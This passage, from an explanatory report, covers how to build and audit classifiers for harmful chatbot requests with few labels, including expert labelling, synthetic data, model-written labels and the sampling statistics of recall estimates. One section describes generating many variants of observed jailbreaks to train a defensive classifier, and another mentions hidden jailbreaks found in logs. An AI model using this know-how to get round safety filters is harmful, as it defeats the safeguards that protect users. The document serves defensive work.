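| Hateful content | 41.7 | 49.1 | 84.3 | 81.8 |

Unlabelled traffic helped most when the provider had no labels from its own traffic. With 60,000 such labels, the unlabelled data made little difference and slightly lowered two of these four scores. Most of the gain in the self-harm score came from the production labels; the synthetic examples alone had raised it only to 8.6%. The experiment does not show how a few hundred production labels would compare, which is what a provider with a small budget needs to know.

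### A few hundred labels from experts

Google has reported much smaller labelled sets for detecting unsafe advertisements. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, combined uncertainty and diversity sampling in these steps:

1. Give a large language model a description of the forbidden content and have it label a large set of ads.
2. Cluster the ads it labelled harmful and the ads it labelled benign separately, and find clusters that overlap.
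3. In each overlapping pair of clusters, find ads that lie close together but have different labels, and send them to experts.
4. Use some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to evaluate it, then repeat.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 90% of ads and would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.5. The experts' κ with one another was 0.81 on an easier task and 0.78 on a harder one.

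Krause and Chang compared models fine-tuned on about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with models fine-tuned on 250 to 450 expert labels chosen in this way. With the expert labels, a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model did as well with the expert labels as with the crowdsourced ones, but no better. The expert label sets were roughly 220 to 400 times smaller than the crowdsourced ones. The 10,000-fold reduction in the report's title refers to larger production models, for which the report gives no detailed results.

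The comparison changes both how the ads were selected and who labelled them. The crowdsourced labels agreed with the experts' labels at only 0.59 and 0.41, so some of the improvement must come from better labels. Krause and Chang did not fine-tune a model on randomly chosen ads with expert labels, which would have separated the two effects. They say that expert labels reliably outperform crowdsourced data only when the experts agree at above 0.8. The evaluation ads also came from the overlapping clusters, so the scores measure performance on difficult cases and do not show how many false alarms the models would raise on ordinary ads.

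### Multiplying a few examples

Staff may have only one confirmed example of a new attack. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether synthetic variants could make up for the shortage. The researchers gave the defender one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model then wrote 1,000 variants per type, keeping the technique but changing the harmful aim. The researchers fine-tuned an existing request classifier with 8 billion parameters on these 5,000 to 6,000 examples and an equal number of logged chatbot requests, which they treated as benign. They then set the threshold so that the system refused as many requests in the training set as before.

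Averaged over three language models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same types and more than 15-fold on altered versions. The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time when the training set was filled by repeating the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants. Variants helped a linear classifier on fixed vectors less, roughly halving its attack success rate, and it did considerably worse on the altered attacks.

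Treating logged requests as benign was safer in this experiment than it would be with raw traffic, because two automatic filters had already screened the log for inappropriate content. Piet and colleagues found 54 hidden jailbreaks among about 19,700 requests from the same log, in a sample they describe as unfiltered. At that rate, 6,000 requests would include about 16 jailbreaks wrongly labelled benign. Thousands of synthetic examples would outnumber these errors, but a provider using positive-unlabelled learning may have only a few dozen confirmed harmful requests to offset them.

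The method assumes that someone notices the first successful attack and that the generating model can imitate it. Peng and colleagues found that many of the model's attempts failed. They also warn that responding after an attack succeeds may be inadequate where one harmful reply could cause great damage. The method needs very few labels, but the provider has to generate the variants, fine-tune the classifier and check that it still handles ordinary requests correctly.

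In August 2026 Ming and colleagues reported that, with the generated examples, recall in Sangfor's system rose from 42.6% to 98.9% on requests that facilitate gambling, and the false positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%. For a new subject like this, the system also generates benign examples, such as requests for help with quitting gambling, so that the classifier cannot score well by flagging every mention of the subject. The developer measured these figures itself, but most of the test requests came from real traffic. The system handled 14 of 15 threats and failed on an attack in a language with little training data, in which the generating models were weak.

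The same work shows that selecting only difficult examples can lower performance. Training on just the generated gambling examples that the old classifier got wrong or classified with low confidence gave an F1 of 90.1%, compared with 97.3% for the whole batch. Adding back some of the easy examples raised F1 to 98.6%. Without them, the training set was lopsided because the old classifier's errors were mostly on harmful requests. A provider that uses uncertainty sampling should therefore keep some ordinary requests in its training set.

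Adding synthetic data can improve a classifier or make it worse. Markov and colleagues raised the AUPRC for hateful content from 41.7% to 55.1% by adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to public data. But when they already had a large, well-labelled set and added twice as many noisy synthetic examples, performance fell.

### Letting a large model write the labels

A large model given the policy can label unlabelled requests as allowed or forbidden, so semi-supervised learning may add little. These labels can then train a classifier small enough to run on all traffic.

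No published study appears to compare the two approaches on harmful requests at equal label counts. Dinută and colleagues compared semi-supervised training only with supervised training, not with model-written labels. The closest evidence comes from *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026), in which Ativo, Tran and colleagues sorted tweets about ten disasters into eight to ten categories, such as damage, injuries and urgent needs.

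The table gives F1 in per cent, averaged over categories and disasters. The last row is for two small classifiers co-trained with the help of labels from GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model from 2024.

| Method | 5 labels per category | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.3 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Self-training | 44.8 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Co-training with GPT-4o's labels | 60.8 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |

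GPT-4o scored 64.1% without any labelled examples. With five labels per category, self-training scored 2.5 points higher than supervised training, and co-training with GPT-4o's labels scored 18.5 points higher. Co-training without those labels scored 39.6%, worse than supervised training. Self-training overtook GPT-4o only at 50 labels per category, or roughly 360 to 500 per disaster. It might need more labels to overtake a newer large model.

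F1 was still close to zero on rare categories, such as tweets about missing people, which made up 13 of the 2,753 training tweets (about 0.5%) in one disaster. The average scores may therefore not predict performance on rare harms.

Labelling texts with a model costs money. Ativo and colleagues paid $17.83 to label 6,463 tweets, so a million texts of that length would cost about $2,800. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, reduced such costs by grouping similar ads, having a large model review one ad per group and copying its verdict to the others. This saving again depends on the cluster assumption. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, built a system that retrieves relevant labelled examples for each new ad and includes them in a large model's prompt. This requires no retraining and allowed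 them to enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days.

An existing guard model, trained to detect harmful content, is a cheaper source of labels, but its labels reflect its developer's policy. Ming and colleagues tested eight open guard models on threats that had got past their own filter. F1 ranged from 7% to 84% on requests that facilitate gambling, and no model exceeded 27% on false claims about territorial sovereignty. The same models scored between 42% and 89% on Aegis, a general safety benchmark. A guard model's labels may therefore be useful for widely forbidden requests but nearly useless for a rule that few other providers have.

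Prevalence estimates from model-written labels also need checking. In a simulation from *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a method that used no human labels overestimated the share of positive items by 21 percentage points when the model barely distinguished positive items from negative ones. The error was 30 points when the model's judgements tended to be reversed. Labelling 10% of the items by hand made the estimates approximately unbiased in both cases.

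### Testing with few labels

Suppose staff label 3,000 random benign requests and the filter flags none of them. If the filter's false positive rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when f is about 0.1%. The test therefore rules out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, n benign requests without a false alarm rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level.

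A filter has to be much better than the limit to pass such a test reliably. With a true rate of 0.03%, it would still produce at least one false alarm in 59% of tests, and a single false alarm raises the limit to about 0.16%.

Recall takes more labels, because only harmful requests provide evidence about it. If the filter catches a share r of n harmful requests, a standard 95% interval for its true recall is

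[r + z²/(2n) ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The table applies this to random audits at 0.5% prevalence in which the filter catches 90% of the harmful requests.

| Random requests labelled | Harmful requests found | Caught | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 9 | 60–98% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 45 | 79–96% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 87–92% |

After labelling 10,000 requests, the provider still cannot tell whether the filter misses one harmful request in five or one in 25. It also could not confirm an improvement of a few points, about the size of the gain from semi-supervised training in the experiment on harmful prompts.

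Labelling mistakes can distort a recall estimate more than sampling error does. If labellers wrongly mark 1% of benign requests as harmful, the audit of 10,000 requests produces about 100 false "harmful" labels alongside the 50 correct ones. A filter that catches 45 of the 50 harmful requests and correctly ignores the 100 mislabelled ones would appear to have a recall of 30% instead of 90%. Having a second person check all 150 removes most of these errors and takes little extra work.

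### Reading more where harm is likely

With unlabelled traffic, staff need fewer labels to measure the false positive rate, because they have to read only requests that the filter flags. Suppose it flags 5,495 of a million requests. Staff read 200 of these at random and find 36 false alarms, or 18%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 24%. That implies between about 730 and 1,310 false alarms among all the flagged requests, or 0.07% to 0.13% of benign requests. A random audit would need thousands of labels to estimate the same rate.

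Missed requests are harder to count because they lie among the many that the filter did not flag. Stratified sampling divides the traffic into parts, usually by score, and samples some parts more heavily than others. If a part contains N requests and staff find k harmful ones among the n they read, the part contains an estimated Nk/n harmful requests. Adding up these estimates gives a total that corrects for the uneven sampling. The table shows a typical result for a filter with a true recall of 90%.

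| Part of the traffic | Requests | Truly harmful | Labelled | Harmful requests found | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,495 | 4,500 | 200 | 164 | 4,506 |
| Next highest scores | 50,000 | 450 | 2,000 | 18 | 450 |
| The rest | 944,505 | 50 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |

Labelling these 5,200 requests finds 182 harmful ones, compared with about 26 in a random sample of the same size. The estimated recall is 4,506/4,956, or 91%. But finding no harmful requests among 3,000 from the last part rules out only rates above 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% there would mean about 940 missed requests and a recall of 76%, even if the other two estimates were exact. Stratification makes the estimate more precise for requests the filter scores as possibly harmful, but a small label budget cannot rule out many harmful requests among those it confidently scores as harmless.

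A second detector with different weaknesses helps because it may give high scores to requests that the filter misses. Piet and colleagues found their 54 hidden jailbreaks this way. They generated a response to each logged request, used a moderation service to pick out about 1,200 prompts with harmful responses, and read those prompts. They did not read a sample of the other prompts, so 54 is only a minimum.

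Stratification also helps to check the labellers. Markov and colleagues found random audits uninformative because nearly all the samples were harmless and easy to agree on. Instead, for each category, they audited ten samples that labellers had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 0.5.

### Keeping the test labels out of tuning

If the provider uses a test set to choose between versions of a classifier, the chosen version's score on that set will tend to be too high. Suppose 20 versions all have a true recall of 80% and make independent errors. On a test set with 50 harmful requests, the highest-scoring version will catch about 45 on average, an apparent recall of 90%. The provider would expect the classifier to miss 10% of harmful requests, but it would miss 20%. Versions of the same classifier tend to make similar errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't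 remove it.

This problem especially affects semi-supervised methods because they have many settings, such as confidence thresholds, the weight on unlabelled examples and the number of neighbours. Published results often depend on more labels than the headline number includes. With five labels per category, Ativo and colleagues trained on 40 to 50 labelled tweets per disaster but had another 224 to 954 for validation. They warn that repeated tuning on a small validation set can select settings that fail on the test data. VLMGuard also used 100 labelled prompts to choose its settings.

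The remedy is to divide the labels before tuning begins. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety* (2024), Google staff labelled several hundred advertisers by hand and split them into three groups. They used two groups to improve a large model's prompt and kept the third for a final check. A provider with few labels can also limit the number of versions it tries, or take its settings from published work and use no labels for tuning.

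### Checking the assumptions on one's own traffic

About 200 labels can show whether a semi-supervised method is worth trying. For example, staff can label the four nearest unlabelled neighbours of each of 50 confirmed harmful requests and count how many are also harmful. They should remove near-duplicates first, because copies of one template would inflate the count. The neighbours of benign requests are no use for this check, because at 0.5% prevalence more than 99% of them will be benign under almost any encoder.

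Suppose 60 of the 200 neighbours are harmful. That is 30%, or 60 times the share in all traffic, so the encoder carries a lot of information about harm. Reading neighbours would find more harmful requests efficiently, but copying the label to them automatically would be wrong 70% of the time. If only two or three of the 200 are harmful, the provider should change or fine-tune the encoder before trying label propagation.

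When a method copies one verdict to a whole cluster, staff can check the harmful verdicts by reading a second, randomly chosen member of each cluster that received one. If the second member is harmless in 40 of 100 clusters, the method is probably grouping requests by topic more than by harm. Checking clusters with a benign verdict takes many more labels, for the same reason that missed requests are hard to count.

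With self-training, staff can check even more directly by reading 100 of the requests pseudo-labelled as harmful before retraining. If only 20 are actually harmful, the provider can raise the pseudo-labelling threshold or use the 100 new labels for ordinary supervised training instead. For consistency training, staff compare 100 requests with their reworded copies and count how often the correct label changes. Even if none of the 100 labels change, the true rate could be as high as 3%, so the sample should include plenty of harmful and borderline requests, where a small change of wording is most likely to change the label.
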